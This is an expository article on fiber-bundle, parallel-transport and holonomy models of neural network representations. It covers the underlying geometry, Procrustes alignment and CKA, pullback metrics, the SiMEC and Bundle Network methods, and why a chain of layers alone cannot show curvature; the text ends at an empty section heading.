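# Fiber-bundle and parallel-transport models of neural network representations

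## Fiber bundles, connections and holonomy explained

Fiber-bundle models of neural networks are proposals for describing the inside of a trained network with differential geometry. A network turns an input into an output through many intermediate vectors, and researchers look in these vectors for features, which are directions that correspond to some property of the input. The proposals place a separate space of features over each point of some underlying space and add a rule for carrying features from one point to the next. Researchers can then test whether carrying a feature between two points along different routes gives the same vector. Physicists describe the electromagnetic field with the same mathematics, and published studies report measurements of route-dependence in vision models and language models.

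A neural network consists of layers, which are functions that take a vector and return another, usually by multiplying it by a matrix of learned weights and then applying a simple nonlinear function to each entry. For a given input, a layer's output vector is called the network's activation, or representation, at that layer. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token. Each layer updates a token's vector h by adding to it, h′ = h + f(h), where f also depends on the vectors of other tokens. This running vector is called the residual stream, and because layers only add to it, its dimension is the same at every layer. The Jacobian of a layer g at an input x is the matrix J of partial derivatives ∂g_i/∂x_j. It gives the best linear approximation to the layer near x, so changing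 the input by a small vector ε changes the output by about Jε. The Jacobian therefore maps directions at one layer to directions at the next, but unlike a rotation, it can stretch some directions and send others to zero.

### Bases, fibers and connections

*Topological insulators and geometry of vector bundles* (Sergeev, 2020) begins with the example of a thin film of fluid flowing over a plane. One can add two possible velocities at the same point, or multiply one of them by a number, so the possible velocities at a point form a vector space. Adding velocities at different points makes no sense, so each point has its own vector space. The plane is the base space, the space of velocities at one point is the fiber over that point, and the whole family of fibers is a bundle. On a curved surface, the fiber of velocities at a point is the tangent plane, the flat plane that touches the surface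 there. But fibers need not be related to the shape of the base. In Sergeev's general definition, the base can be any smooth space, and the fibers can be any vector spaces that vary smoothly from point to point. The fibers must therefore all have the same dimension, which is a real restriction when they come from data.

Such a family is a bundle if, near every base point, it looks like a plain product of a small region of the base with one standard fiber. Weiler, Verlinde and colleagues (2021), in *Coordinate Independent Convolutional Networks*, illustrate this with two bundles over a circle, each with a short line segment as its fiber. If the segments stand upright, they form a cylinder. If they tip over gradually, so that they are upside down after one trip around the circle, they form a Möbius strip. The cylinder is a trivial bundle, meaning that it is a product over its entire base. The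 Möbius strip looks just like the cylinder over any short arc of the circle, but it is nontrivial because no relabeling of the fibers makes the whole strip a product.

Writing a vector in a fiber as a list of numbers requires choosing axes for that fiber. A gauge is a choice of axes for every fiber over some region. Similarly, surveyors at different places might each use a map grid turned at an arbitrary angle, so two of them can observe the same wind and write down different numbers. A quantity is gauge-invariant if it does not depend on the choice of gauge.

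A bundle does not specify which vector in one fiber corresponds to a given vector in the next. A connection is a rule that specifies this for neighboring fibers. Parallel transport applies the rule step by step along a path, much as a walker might carry a spear without turning it. In *Steerable Neural ODEs on Homogeneous Spaces*, Andersdotter, Persson and Ohlsson (2026) stress that the connection is additional structure, not determined by the bundle's topology. In the networks they propose, training selects the connection. *Transports along Paths in Fibre Bundles* (Iliev, 1994) sets out rules that transport must satisfy. Transport along two joined paths is the first transport followed by the second, and transport along a reversed path is the inverse, so carrying a vector along a path and back the same way returns the original vector.

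The holonomy of a closed loop is the net transformation that a vector undergoes when it is parallel-transported around the loop. *Mathematics of Spacetime* (2026) explains, for tangent vectors, that holonomy is an invertible linear map from the starting fiber to itself. In a flat plane it is always the identity, because every path between two points gives the same result. Curvature describes the holonomy of very small loops. Around a tiny parallelogram with sides εu and δv, the holonomy is approximately I + εδF(u, v), where the matrix F(u, v) is the curvature and depends on the two directions. A connection with F = 0 everywhere is flat.

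### An arrow on a sphere

Sergeev suggests trying this with a pen and an outstretched arm. A walker starts at the north pole of a sphere of radius 1, carrying an arrow that points along the meridian of longitude 0. The walker follows that meridian to the equator with the arrow pointing straight ahead, so it points south on arrival. The walker then turns and goes east along the equator for a quarter of its length, while the arrow keeps pointing south, at a right angle to the path. Finally, the walker goes north along the meridian of longitude 90, with the arrow pointing backward. Back at the pole, the arrow points along the meridian of longitude 90 instead of longitude 0. It has turned by 90 degrees, although the walker never turned it.

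The loop encloses one eighth of the sphere. A unit sphere has area 4π, so the enclosed area is π/2, which equals the 90-degree turn in radians. *From Foucault's Pendulum to the Gauss-Bonnet Theorem* (Stoytchev, 2017) proves that on a unit sphere, the angle a vector turns when transported around a simple loop always equals the area inside the loop. It also proves that on any smooth surface, if the loop can shrink to a point, the angle equals the integral of the surface's curvature over the region inside.

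For a circle drawn around the pole there is an elementary derivation, which Stoytchev sketches. Let r be the distance from the pole to the circle, measured along the sphere. Set a paper cone on the sphere like a hat, so that it touches the sphere exactly along the circle. Transport depends only on the tangent planes along the path, and cone and sphere share those, so the arrow turns by the same amount on both. Now slit the cone and lay it flat. It becomes a disc of radius tan r with a wedge missing. A full disc of that radius has circumference 2π tan r, while the circle on the sphere has length only 2π sin r. The missing wedge therefore has the angle

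2π(tan r − sin r) / tan r = 2π(1 − cos r),

and this is the angle by which the arrow comes home turned. It is also the area of the cap inside the circle. For r = 0.1 the formula gives about 0.031 radians, and for r = 0.2 about 0.125. Doubling the radius makes the turn four times as large, because for small r the expression is close to πr², the area of a flat disc.

Foucault's pendulum is a physical example of parallel transport. The Earth's rotation carries the pendulum around a circle of latitude, and nothing turns its plane of swing about the vertical, so the plane is parallel transported. Stoytchev notes that in Paris the plane rotates by 271.1 degrees relative to the ground in one sidereal day. The remaining 88.9 degrees of a full turn are about 1.55 radians, which equals the area north of Paris's latitude on a globe of radius 1.

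Experimenters can use the area law to test whether curvature causes an observed rotation by comparing loops of different sizes. If it does, halving the size of a small loop should cut the rotation to about a quarter, whereas errors in estimating the transport need not shrink in that way. *Raytracing Black Holes with AI Accelerators* (2026) points out that any curved space looks flat to experiments too small and too insensitive to resolve the effect. Very large loops can also mislead, because an angle is defined only up to full turns. For example, the equator of a unit sphere encloses an area of 2π, so an arrow carried around it returns unchanged.

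### A triangle of matrices

A network supplies a finite number of activations and no smooth surface, so in practice the loop is a polygon, and the smallest is a triangle. Put a fiber at each of the corners A, B and C and choose axes in each. On every edge write the matrix that converts the coordinates of a vector at one end into the coordinates of the transported vector at the other. By Iliev's composition rule the holonomy is then a product of three matrices,

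H = R_CA R_BC R_AB,

with the first edge on the right because the matrices act on column vectors.

If the axes at corners A, B and C on a flat sheet are at 0, 30 and 70 degrees to the edge of the page, an arrow that keeps its direction has different coordinates at each corner. The three matrices are rotations by −30, −40 and +70 degrees, and their product is the identity even though none of them is. On the octant of the sphere, the axes at the pole can point toward longitudes 0 and 90, and the axes at the two corners on the equator can point east and north. The edge matrices are then rotations by −90, 0 and 180 degrees, and their product is a rotation by 90 degrees, which matches the result of the walk.

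This example also shows why a single edge matrix means little. Rotating the axes at B by g changes R_AB to gR_AB and R_BC to R_BC g⁻¹, and the two changes cancel in the product. Weiler and colleagues derive the general law, in which a transport matrix picks up one factor from the gauge at each end. A suitable choice of axes can turn any two of the three edge matrices into the identity, but the third then contains the entire holonomy. Only a change of axes at the starting corner can affect H, replacing it with gHg⁻¹. In two dimensions rotations commute, so H stays the same. In higher dimensions the entries of H change, but its eigenvalues, and therefore its rotation angles, do not. The distance from H to the identity, ‖H − I‖ (the square root of the sum of squared entries), is also unchanged as long as g is a rotation or reflection.

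### What curvature depends on

Nontrivial bundles and curved connections can each occur without the other. Every bundle over a contractible base is trivial, where contractible means that the base can shrink continuously, within itself, to a single point. A disc and the whole of d-dimensional space are contractible, but a circle and a sphere are not. For a vector bundle over a disc, we can show this by choosing axes at the center and carrying them outward along each radius with any connection. This gives one consistent set of axes over the entire disc, which is what it means for a vector bundle to be trivial. Sergeev sets the same construction as an exercise on the sphere, with the meridians as the radii. It works everywhere except at the south pole, where the axes carried along different meridians conflict. Some such failure is unavoidable, because every smooth tangent vector field on the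 sphere vanishes somewhere.

A polar cap, however, is contractible, so its tangent bundle is trivial, yet an arrow carried around the circle of radius 0.1 inside it still turns by 0.031 radians. For a simpler example, let the base be a plane with coordinates x and y, let the fiber over each point be a copy of a second plane, and let a small step (dx, dy) turn the arrow by x·dy radians. Around a rectangle of width a and height b with one corner at the origin, only the far vertical side contributes, and the total turn is ab. The arrow turns by the enclosed area around any loop, even though the bundle is a product. The space of all possible activations at a layer is also contractible, so no bundle over the whole of it can have a Möbius-like twist, though a connection on such a bundle may well be curved.

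Conversely, a flat connection can still change a vector carried around a loop. On a Möbius strip, one can slide the fibers along without any local turning, so the connection is flat, but a full trip around the circle flips every vector. A cone without its tip is also flat, but an arrow carried around the missing tip comes back turned. A rotation around a loop is therefore evidence of curvature only if the loop can shrink to a point within the base. Inferring curvature from a triangle of data points thus assumes that the data would fill in the middle.

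Curvature is also a property of the chosen connection, not of a collection of vectors. Sergeev compares two instruments built by Foucault that illustrate this, the gyroscope and the pendulum. A gyroscope keeps its axis fixed in the surrounding three-dimensional space. After being carried around any loop on the Earth, it points in its original direction, so its rule of comparison is flat. A pendulum must keep its plane of swing upright, and the arrow that marks this plane must stay in the local tangent plane. Its rule is to move the arrow a short way without turning it in the surrounding space, project it onto the new tangent plane, and repeat. This rule turned the arrow by 90 degrees on the octant, whereas a gyroscope carried along the same path would not have turned at all. Both results are correct because the two instruments follow different connections on the same sphere.

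The activations of one layer all lie in a common space, and so do the residual-stream vectors of all layers. The flat rule, which treats two vectors as the same if their entries are the same, is therefore always available for comparing them. An investigator who finds holonomy has used some other rule, and readers can fairly ask why that rule should apply to the network. Weiler and colleagues observe that ordinary convolutional networks, the standard image-processing design, implicitly use the flat rule, since they add up features from different parts of an image without converting them first.

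Projection also has the practical difficulty that it works only in small steps. The arrow that points toward longitude 0 at the pole is perpendicular to the tangent plane at the first equatorial corner of the octant, so projecting it there in one step reduces its length to zero. Nine steps of 10 degrees preserve 87 percent of its length, and ninety steps of 1 degree preserve nearly 99 percent. A study that estimates tangent planes at widely separated activations is closer to the single-step case.

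A space can be bent within a surrounding space without being intrinsically curved. *Raytracing Black Holes with AI Accelerators* separates intrinsic from extrinsic geometry using a two-dimensional creature on a sphere, which can discover the curvature without leaving the surface. A creature confined to a curve can only measure distance along it, so it can't distinguish a spiral from a straight line of equal length. Any small round trip along the curve must retrace its path, so transport always cancels. Some surfaces are also bent but intrinsically flat, such as Stoytchev's cone, which is made from flat paper. If activations trace an arc or a spiral as one quantity in the input varies, their path is bent in the surrounding space, and the network may use the bend. However, this bend is not evidence of the curvature that produces holonomy, because that curvature requires a base with at least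 two dimensions.

### Procrustes alignment and CKA

An experiment on a network needs edge matrices, and the usual way to estimate one is Procrustes alignment. Feed the same n inputs to two places in a network, or to two networks, and write the activations as the rows of two matrices X and Y, each with n rows and d columns, after subtracting the mean of every column. Procrustes alignment finds the orthogonal matrix Q (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) that minimizes

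‖XQ − Y‖².

The best Q is UVᵀ, where XᵀY = USVᵀ is the singular value decomposition, U and V are orthogonal, and S is diagonal with non-negative entries s₁, s₂ and so on. If this Q includes a reflection and a pure rotation is needed, the sign of the column of U for the smallest singular value is reversed. The misfit after the best alignment is ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2(s₁ + … + s_d). It doesn't change when either set of activations is rotated, reflected or shifted, or when their overall scale changes, provided both matrices are first rescaled to unit size. Stretching a single axis does change it. The matrix Q itself depends on the axes: if X becomes XA and Y becomes YB, with A and B orthogonal, then Q becomes AᵀQB. This is the two-ended gauge law of a transport matrix, written for rows instead of columns, so Q can serve as an edge of the triangle.

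The procedure returns an orthogonal matrix Q even when the two sets match badly, so Q is hard to interpret without the misfit. If there are fewer inputs than dimensions, XᵀY cannot have full rank, and the alignment is arbitrary in the directions the inputs do not cover. Holonomy is also harder to interpret when the same inputs supply the activations at all three corners of a triangle. If each set of activations is an exact rotation of the next, a trip around the triangle maps X to itself, so XH = X, and H must be the identity if X has full rank. Any holonomy measured with shared inputs therefore comes from the part of the data that rotations do not fit, which may be a real difference in shape or may be noise. This argument does not apply if each edge uses different inputs.

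Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the same two matrices but returns only a score between 0 and 1. In its common linear form it is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

again with centered columns. Equivalently, it compares the table of inner products between all pairs of inputs at one place with the corresponding table at the other. X and Y may therefore have different numbers of columns. Shifts, rotations, reflections and changes of overall scale leave the score alone; a general invertible linear map does not. Since X and XQ score exactly 1 for every orthogonal Q, CKA cannot detect the rotation that a transport experiment is after.

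A CKA score can also be high when two representations have nothing in common in some directions. The numerator is the sum of the squared singular values s₁² + s₂² + …, so directions of large variance dominate it. Let X have two uncorrelated columns of lengths 10 and 1, and let Y have the same first column but a different second column, of length 1 and uncorrelated with both columns of X. CKA is then 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999, even though X and Y share only one of their two directions. Procrustes alignment has a singular value of zero in the other direction, so its alignment there is arbitrary.

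Both methods take the two sets of activations as given. Which sets to compare depends on the bundle, and the proposals differ first in what they take as its base. If the base is only the sequence of layers, it is a line, so every closed path retraces itself and there can be no curvature, however much each layer rotates its input. A continuous space of inputs with two or more dimensions contains loops that don't retrace themselves. So does a grid of layers and inputs, where a loop can go up one layer, across to a second input, back down, and across to the first input. Contexts or tokens form a finite set, which has loops only once someone defines which points are neighbors.

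## Layers as maps that carry a metric and merge inputs

Geometry can describe how each layer stretches, turns or flattens the space of inputs, even though a sequence of layers contains no loops. In 2017, Hauser and Ray, in *Principles of Riemannian Geometry in Neural Networks*, treated a network as a series of coordinate changes on one fixed space, the data manifold. A manifold is a space that looks like ordinary flat space near each of its points, as the surface of a sphere does. The data manifold contains the inputs, for example all photographs of a certain kind. Each layer leaves its points unchanged and only gives them new coordinates, as when switching from Cartesian to polar coordinates in the plane. On this view, training a classifier means finding coordinates in which flat boundaries separate the classes.

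Residual layers, which add their output to their input, fit this description well. Hauser and Ray write such a layer as

x_(l+1) = x_l + f(x_l; l) Δl,

where Δl = 1/L in a network of L layers. This is Euler's method for solving the differential equation dx/dl = f(x; l) numerically, with depth in the role of time. As L grows and the steps shrink, the layers approach a smooth flow that carries every input along its own path. Hauser and Ray also propose a second-order version, which adds the previous step x_l − x_(l−1) to the update, so that points keep some momentum.

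An ordinary residual network contains no factor Δl, and Hauser and Ray assume that the learned weights absorb it. The differential equation is therefore a good approximation only if each layer changes the vector only slightly and neighboring layers do similar things. They cite one result that suggests this can hold, in which a residual image classifier lost only 0.2 percent in accuracy when its blocks of equal width had to share weights.

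### The pullback metric

A metric assigns lengths to small steps. At each point it is a symmetric matrix g, and a small step v has length √(vᵀgv). If g is the identity matrix, this is Pythagoras' theorem. Hauser and Ray choose this ordinary metric at the output, because a well-trained classifier puts inputs of one class close together there, and then work backward. A step v at layer l becomes the step Jv at layer l + 1, where J is the layer's Jacobian, so its squared length there is (Jv)ᵀ g_(l+1) (Jv). The matrix that gives the same length at layer l is

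g_l = Jᵀ g_(l+1) J,

the pullback of the later metric. Repeating this step down to the input gives a metric that measures how strongly the output responds to any small change of the input. For a residual layer, J = I + Δl ∂f/∂x, so small steps in depth change the metric only slightly.

Suppose a layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, so that J = diag(2, 0.5). If the metric after the layer is Euclidean, the metric before it is diag(4, 0.25). Under this metric, a unit step along the first axis has length 2, and one along the second has length 0.5. The unit circle after the layer corresponds to an ellipse before it that extends 0.5 from its center along the first axis and 2 along the second. If the preceding layer rotates the plane by 90 degrees, the axes swap and the pullback through both layers is diag(0.25, 4).

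Hauser and Ray restate this procedure in the language of bundles. The base is the data manifold, and the fiber over each point is a "metric fibre space". For a manifold of dimension d, the elements of this fiber are d × d matrices that turn a pair of vectors into a number, as a metric does. Each layer acts on the fiber through its Jacobian, which must be invertible, and Hauser and Ray say that the result is the pullback formula in abstract form. The action at each point is a change of gauge, which rewrites the same metric in other coordinates. It does not specify how to carry a vector from one input to another, so the layers alone do not supply a connection.

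A metric without zero lengths determines a rule for parallel transport, the same one that turned the arrow on the sphere. In the simplest case, where all layers have the same width and smooth inverses, this rule is flat because the output coordinates form a grid on the data manifold in which Pythagoras' theorem holds everywhere. Transport then keeps a vector's entries in this grid fixed. The ellipses at the input may still vary from point to point, but this variation isn't evidence of curvature. A layer that increases the width can introduce curvature, because it can bend a plane into, say, part of a sphere, and the pullback metric is the metric of the bent surface.

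Hauser and Ray's experiments use networks with two units per layer and the smooth activation function tanh to separate interleaved spirals in the plane. A plain network, a residual network and a second-order network all did this with zero error, but the points jumped about in the plain network and moved smoothly in the other two. Hauser and Ray also computed the pullback metric in a small residual network and drew its ellipses at each layer. They calculated the ellipses from the formula, so the drawing illustrates the theory but does not test it.

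Another comparison used batch sizes (the number of examples per training step) of 300 and 1,000. Both runs reached zero error, but with the smaller batches the spirals seemed to break into pieces by layer 4. A continuous network cannot tear a connected curve, so the gaps must be places where the network stretched the curve so far that few sampled points remained. All of these runs used tanh and a constant width, so none of them changed the dimension or included a layer that discards information.

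### Layers that discard information

Most networks change width between layers. Hauser and Ray allow for this if the rank of each layer's Jacobian, the number of independent directions the layer preserves, is the same at every point. They then define the dimension of the data manifold as the width of the narrowest layer, so the manifold depends on the network as well as the data. The same photographs would form a 10-dimensional manifold in a network whose narrowest layer has 10 units, and a 50-dimensional manifold in one whose narrowest layer has 50.

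ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative entries with zero, causes a more serious problem. Hauser and Ray acknowledge that it has no inverse, so it is not a proper change of coordinates. They add that a residual network with ReLU is invertible, but this is not always true. For example, the one-dimensional residual layer h′ = h − max(0, h) sends every positive number to zero. A residual layer is guaranteed to be one-to-one if the change in f is always less than a fixed fraction of the change in its input, which holds when Δl is small enough.

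Now let the layer in the two-dimensional example be a ReLU. Where the first coordinate is positive and the second is negative, ReLU sets the second coordinate to zero, so its Jacobian is diag(1, 0). The pullback metric is then also diag(1, 0). The straight path between (1, −1) and (1, −3) has length zero under this metric, so the distance between the two points is zero. Both points map to (1, 0), so every later layer gives the same output for both.

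Mathematicians also use the word fiber for the set of all inputs that a map sends to a given output y. The two uses agree because every bundle has a projection onto its base, and the fiber over a base point is the set that the projection sends to that point. But here the base is the space of outputs, and the fiber is a subset of the input space that may be curved and need not be a vector space.

### Following directions of zero length

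In *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I*, Benfenati and Marta (2022) develop a theory of these merged inputs. They again pull back an ordinary metric from the output, but allow the result to be singular, meaning that some nonzero steps have length zero. The distance between two inputs is the greatest lower bound on the lengths of the paths between them, and inputs at distance zero from each other form an equivalence class. Under their assumptions, all inputs in a class have the same output, the classes are the points of a smooth manifold, and the input space is a fiber bundle over that manifold with the classes as fibers.

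One of their examples is a two-layer network with two inputs that computes ln(1 + (1 + e^(2x+y))⁴). Because the output depends only on 2x + y, the pullback metric has rank 1, its zero-length direction at every point is (1, −2), and the classes are the parallel lines along which 2x + y is constant. In general, a class is only one connected piece of the set of inputs with a given output. For instance, a function with several valleys can take the same value on several closed curves, each of which is a separate class.

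Benfenati and Marta (2021), in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II*, turn this into an algorithm, SiMEC. At a given input, it computes the pullback metric, finds the eigenvector with eigenvalue zero, takes a small step along it and repeats. It reverses the eigenvector's sign where necessary to avoid turning back. A companion algorithm, SiMExp, steps along an eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue and so moves to another class.

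They trained a small network with smooth sigmoid activations on the function e^(x²+y²−2), whose level curves are circles. Starting from (0.25, 0.25), SiMEC took 1.5 million steps of size 0.000002 and traced a nearly circular curve, along which the output stayed within a millionth of 0.154072. With steps of size 0.05, the path followed the circle only briefly. On a poorly trained version of the network, SiMEC traced an egg-shaped curve, but the output along it was just as constant. So the algorithm recovers the network's level curves whether or not the network has learned the right function.

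In another experiment, they trained a classifier to tell whether a point lies above a sine curve, then combined both algorithms to find all points that the network places above the curve with at least 90 percent probability. The search missed an area near the top edge of the data. The level curves through that area met the search path only outside the region the training points came from.

A step that changes the output can also include movement within the class being left, and the metric doesn't determine how much, because it assigns that movement no length. SiMExp steps perpendicular to the zero-length directions, as measured in the ordinary coordinates of the input. Making such a choice at every input gives a connection on the bundle of merged inputs. The connection converts a path of outputs into a path of inputs, and when the outputs form a closed loop, the path of inputs may end at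 a different point in the fiber where it began. Benfenati and Marta use SiMExp on networks with a single output, where every loop retraces itself, so no holonomy could appear in their experiments.

For images, the fibers have very many dimensions. In *A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III*, Benfenati and Marta (2024) consider MNIST, whose images of handwritten digits have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels each. They subtract the ten output classes to get a fiber dimension of 774. By the rule in their 2021 paper it should be 775, since ten probabilities that add up to 1 have only nine degrees of freedom. Covering such a fiber with a grid is impractical, as they calculate that ten rounds of stepping in all directions would produce more than 10^2329 points. The 2024 version of SiMEC therefore performs a random walk, picking one zero-length direction at random at each step.

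In the 2021 paper, Benfenati and Marta hoped that exploring a class would yield realistic new samples. The zero-length directions alone give little reason to expect this, because they lead to every input the network treats alike. Apart from the limits on pixel values, nothing keeps the walk near images that look like digits.

### Merged sets of unequal shape

The fibers of a bundle over a connected base all have the same shape, but the sets of inputs that a layer merges often do not. ReLU on the plane is the simplest case. A point with two positive coordinates comes only from itself, the point (1, 0) comes from the half-line of inputs (1, y) with y ≤ 0, and the origin comes from an entire quadrant. These fibers have dimensions 0, 1 and 2, and the rank of the Jacobian drops correspondingly from 2 to 1 to 0 as the input crosses the axes.

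To exclude such jumps, Benfenati and Marta assume in the first two papers that activation functions are smooth and invertible, which rules out ReLU, and that all weight matrices have full rank. They defend the second assumption by noting that a matrix with entries drawn from a continuous distribution has full rank with probability 1, but training does not draw weights at random. A matrix of full rank can also shrink some direction by a factor of a million, and for most practical purposes the network then merges inputs that differ only in that direction.

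The assumptions also allow the rank to jump in a network that first widens and then narrows, such as the one in the circle experiment, which has two inputs, two layers of five units and one output. A smooth function that is constant along a closed curve has a maximum or minimum somewhere inside, and its derivatives vanish there. For e^(x²+y²−2) this happens at the origin, where the rank falls from 1 to 0, so the fiber is a single point while the nearby fibers are circles. The 2024 paper deals with this by removing the points where all derivatives vanish and requiring that no layer increase the dimension of the manifold.

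That paper also extends the theory to ReLU by allowing functions that are differentiable everywhere except on a set of measure zero. For ReLU on the plane, this set consists of the two axes. Removing them leaves four quadrants, on which the map has ranks 2, 1, 1 and 0. Each quadrant is a bundle over its own image, but the four bundles do not join into a single bundle.

Even constant rank is not sufficient. If the inputs fill an open U-shaped region of the plane and the network outputs the height of a point, the Jacobian is (0, 1) everywhere, so its rank never changes. But a horizontal line meets the region in one segment if it passes below the notch and in two if it passes through the notch. Counting the two segments as separate classes doesn't help, because the space of classes then forks like a Y and is not a manifold. In practice, a limited range of inputs can have the same effect, since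 a level curve that leaves the range and later returns is in two pieces within it.

### Learning to generate fibers

Courts and Kvinge (2021), in *Bundle Networks*, define the fiber over a label y as the set of inputs whose correct label is y, regardless of what any trained classifier would predict. Their motivating problem comes from materials science, where an engineer may want to see all the processing conditions that would give a material a certain strength. They aim to sample inputs from a fiber with the frequencies found in the data, which a walk along zero-length directions does not do.

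A Bundle Network imitates the local product structure of a bundle. A clustering algorithm first divides the labels into neighborhoods. For each neighborhood, an invertible network maps an input x to a pair (y, z), where y is the label and z is a position within the fiber. To sample a fiber, one fixes y, draws z from a simple distribution and runs the network backward. Training penalizes wrong labels in the forward direction and mismatches between generated and real points in the backward direction. For tasks with a finite number of labels, Courts and Kvinge make each label its own neighborhood, so the base is a set of isolated points with no paths between them for transport to follow.

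Courts and Kvinge tested the method on four datasets. Two are synthetic surfaces, a torus and a Möbius band, with 1,000 points each and a circle as the base. The other two are Wine Quality, where the task is to predict a wine's quality and color from 11 measurements, and Airfoil Noise, where the task is to predict a sound level from 5. The baselines were generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to produce samples that a second network cannot tell from real data. A conditional GAN (CGAN) also receives the desired label. They built a variant, CGAN-local, that receives the neighborhood as well, so it has the same information as a Bundle Network.

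For 15 labels per dataset, they compared 200 generated points with real points from the same fiber. The scores below are Wasserstein-1 distances, the minimum average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other set, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Bundle Network | CGAN | CGAN-local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torus | 0.251 | 7.996 | 0.450 |
| Möbius band | 0.279 | 9.860 | 8.228 |
| Wine Quality | 1.917 | 3.666 | 2.926 |
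| Airfoil Noise | 3.124 | 3.563 | 3.076 |

The Bundle Network had the best score on three datasets, and on Airfoil Noise its confidence interval overlaps with that of CGAN-local. It also came first on all four datasets at reproducing the entire distribution. But some of the margins reflect weak competing models. The torus has a ring of radius 8 and a tube of radius 2, so the CGAN's average error of 8 means that it put its points far from the requested fiber. CGAN-local, which was given the neighborhood, came much closer on the torus, which suggests that the division into neighborhoods accounts for much of the gain.

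Two further experiments bear on whether good scores are evidence of a bundle. In the first, Courts and Kvinge drew z either from a circle or from a one-dimensional Gaussian (bell curve). The circle gave better results on both the torus and the Möbius band, even though the fibers of the torus are circles and those of the Möbius band are line segments. On the fibers of the Möbius band, it scored 0.231, against 0.411 for the Gaussian. The better-scoring choice of z therefore does not indicate the true shape of the fiber.

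The second experiment used a "sliced torus", whose fiber shrinks from a full circle to a point and grows back. This is not a bundle, yet the fiberwise score was 0.195, slightly better than on the ordinary torus. The score for the entire distribution was worse, at 1.243 against 0.461, and the network performed visibly worse near the point where the circle vanishes. An invertible network cannot map a circle of z values to a single point, but it can make the circle very small, which adds little error in this metric. Courts and Kvinge warn against expecting real data to form a fiber bundle "on the nose" and present the bundle as a template for the architecture. They also report that training is slow and that the method in its current form does not suit images.

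Their comparison did not include conditional normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that take the label as an additional input but have no bundle structure. Coda, Courts and colleagues (2022) included them in *Fiber Bundle Morphisms as a Framework for Modeling Many-to-Many Maps*, which extends the method to tasks where one input can also have several outputs. They tested both directions, from inputs to outputs and back, on three synthetic datasets. The extended model had the lowest Wasserstein-1 distance for entire distributions in four of the six cases. For the distributions at single inputs or outputs, which correspond to fibers, it had the lowest distance in two cases and the conditional flows had the lowest in three. The flows needed a separate model for each direction and failed on a dataset where each input has two distinct possible outputs.

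## Measured maps from one layer to the next

The most literal fiber-bundle model of a network takes depth as its base, with each layer as a point and the space of activation vectors at that layer as the fiber over it. A matrix carries features from one layer to the next. Researchers have estimated such matrices in many networks, and some predict the next layer well. But a chain of these matrices cannot have curvature, however accurate they are.

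### Why depth alone has no curvature

Every closed path through a sequence of layers retraces itself, whether depth is discrete or continuous. *Consistent Geometric Deep Learning via Hilbert Bundles and Cellular Sheaves* (2026) states the general result that every starting vector has exactly one parallel continuation along a given path. Since two layers have essentially only one path between them, transporting a vector from one to the other can give only one result.

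Let T_l be the matrix that carries a vector from layer l to layer l + 1, and suppose it has an inverse. If we choose axes at the first layer and use these matrices to carry them to every later layer, each T_l is the identity in the carried axes. This works even for random invertible matrices, so good maps between neighboring layers are not evidence of any particular geometry. If a layer discards information, T_l has no inverse and vectors cannot be carried back down.

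### The depth-by-input square

A loop that encloses an area needs a second direction, and the obvious candidate is the input. Let two network inputs produce the activations x and x′ at some layer, and let g be the function from this layer to the next, with Jacobian J. The points x, x′, g(x) and g(x′) are the corners of a square. Now carry a vector v from x to g(x′) by both routes. Use the Jacobian to go up a layer, and the flat rule, which leaves the entries of a vector as they are, to change the input:

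- Input first, then up: v remains v at x′ and becomes J(x′)v.
- Up first, then input: v becomes J(x)v and remains J(x)v at g(x′).

The results differ by (J(x′) − J(x))v. In a residual layer, J is the identity plus the Jacobian of f, so the identity cancels and the difference depends only on f. If x′ = x + εu for a small ε, the difference is approximately ε times the second derivative of g in the directions u and v. The difference is zero everywhere only if g is affine (a linear map plus a constant). For example, the one-dimensional layer h′ = h + h² has derivative 1 + 2h. With x = 1 and x′ = 1.5, a vector of length 1 has length 4 after the first route and 3 after the second.

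This is curvature in the technical sense, but it measures only how much the layer's derivative J varies, which is ordinary nonlinearity. In a ReLU network, J changes in jumps. *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (2026) explains that such a network is affine on each region of inputs that switch on the same units, so J is constant there. The square closes exactly if x and x′ lie in the same region, but generally not otherwise.

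The mismatch also depends on using the flat rule at both layers. If J is invertible, one could instead match v at x with J(x′)⁻¹J(x)v at x′, and the mismatch would disappear in every square.

Chang and Chang (2025), in *Inverse-Free Wilson Loops for Transformers*, use a second token instead of a second input. Their base is a grid of token positions and layers, and the Jacobian of attention carries a vector from one token to another. They compare two routes to the same corner, which avoids inverting any matrix. They propose the mismatch between the routes as a warning sign that a model's output depends on the order of its operations. The paper contains no measurements yet, and they do not claim that a transformer contains a continuous bundle.

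### CKA across layers

The earliest evidence that layers resemble each other comes from similarity scores, which do not produce a map from one layer to the next. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) applied CKA to convolutional image classifiers made deeper by repeating their layers two, four or eight times. In the deepest network, more than half of the layers closely resembled the last one. Consistent with this, the accuracy of simple classifiers trained on each layer's activations stopped rising less than halfway through the network.

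*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) used CKA partly because the neurons of different layers have no natural one-to-one matching. Plots of CKA for all pairs of layers often show large blocks of mutually similar layers. According to *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022), the layers in a block pass along one dominant principal component, and the same few inputs dominate throughout the block. High scores within a block may therefore give little information about the many directions with smaller variance.

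In language models, similarity does not fall evenly with depth either. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) used CKA to find layers where the representation changes abruptly, which were also the layers most susceptible to change during fine-tuning. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) found a short early block, a large middle block and a late block in its CKA plots. Across thirteen models, it found 3.6 to 15.9 times as many non-adjacent as adjacent pairs of layers with a CKA of at least 0.8.

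That ratio is less impressive than it sounds because most pairs of layers are non-adjacent. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, which form 47 adjacent pairs and 1,081 non-adjacent pairs. Its ratio of 4.35 means that at most 19 percent of the non-adjacent pairs reached 0.8. CKA also ignores the order of inputs along a path, so *Gauge-invariant representation holonomy* (2026) presents holonomy as a complement to it.

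### Fitted maps in language models

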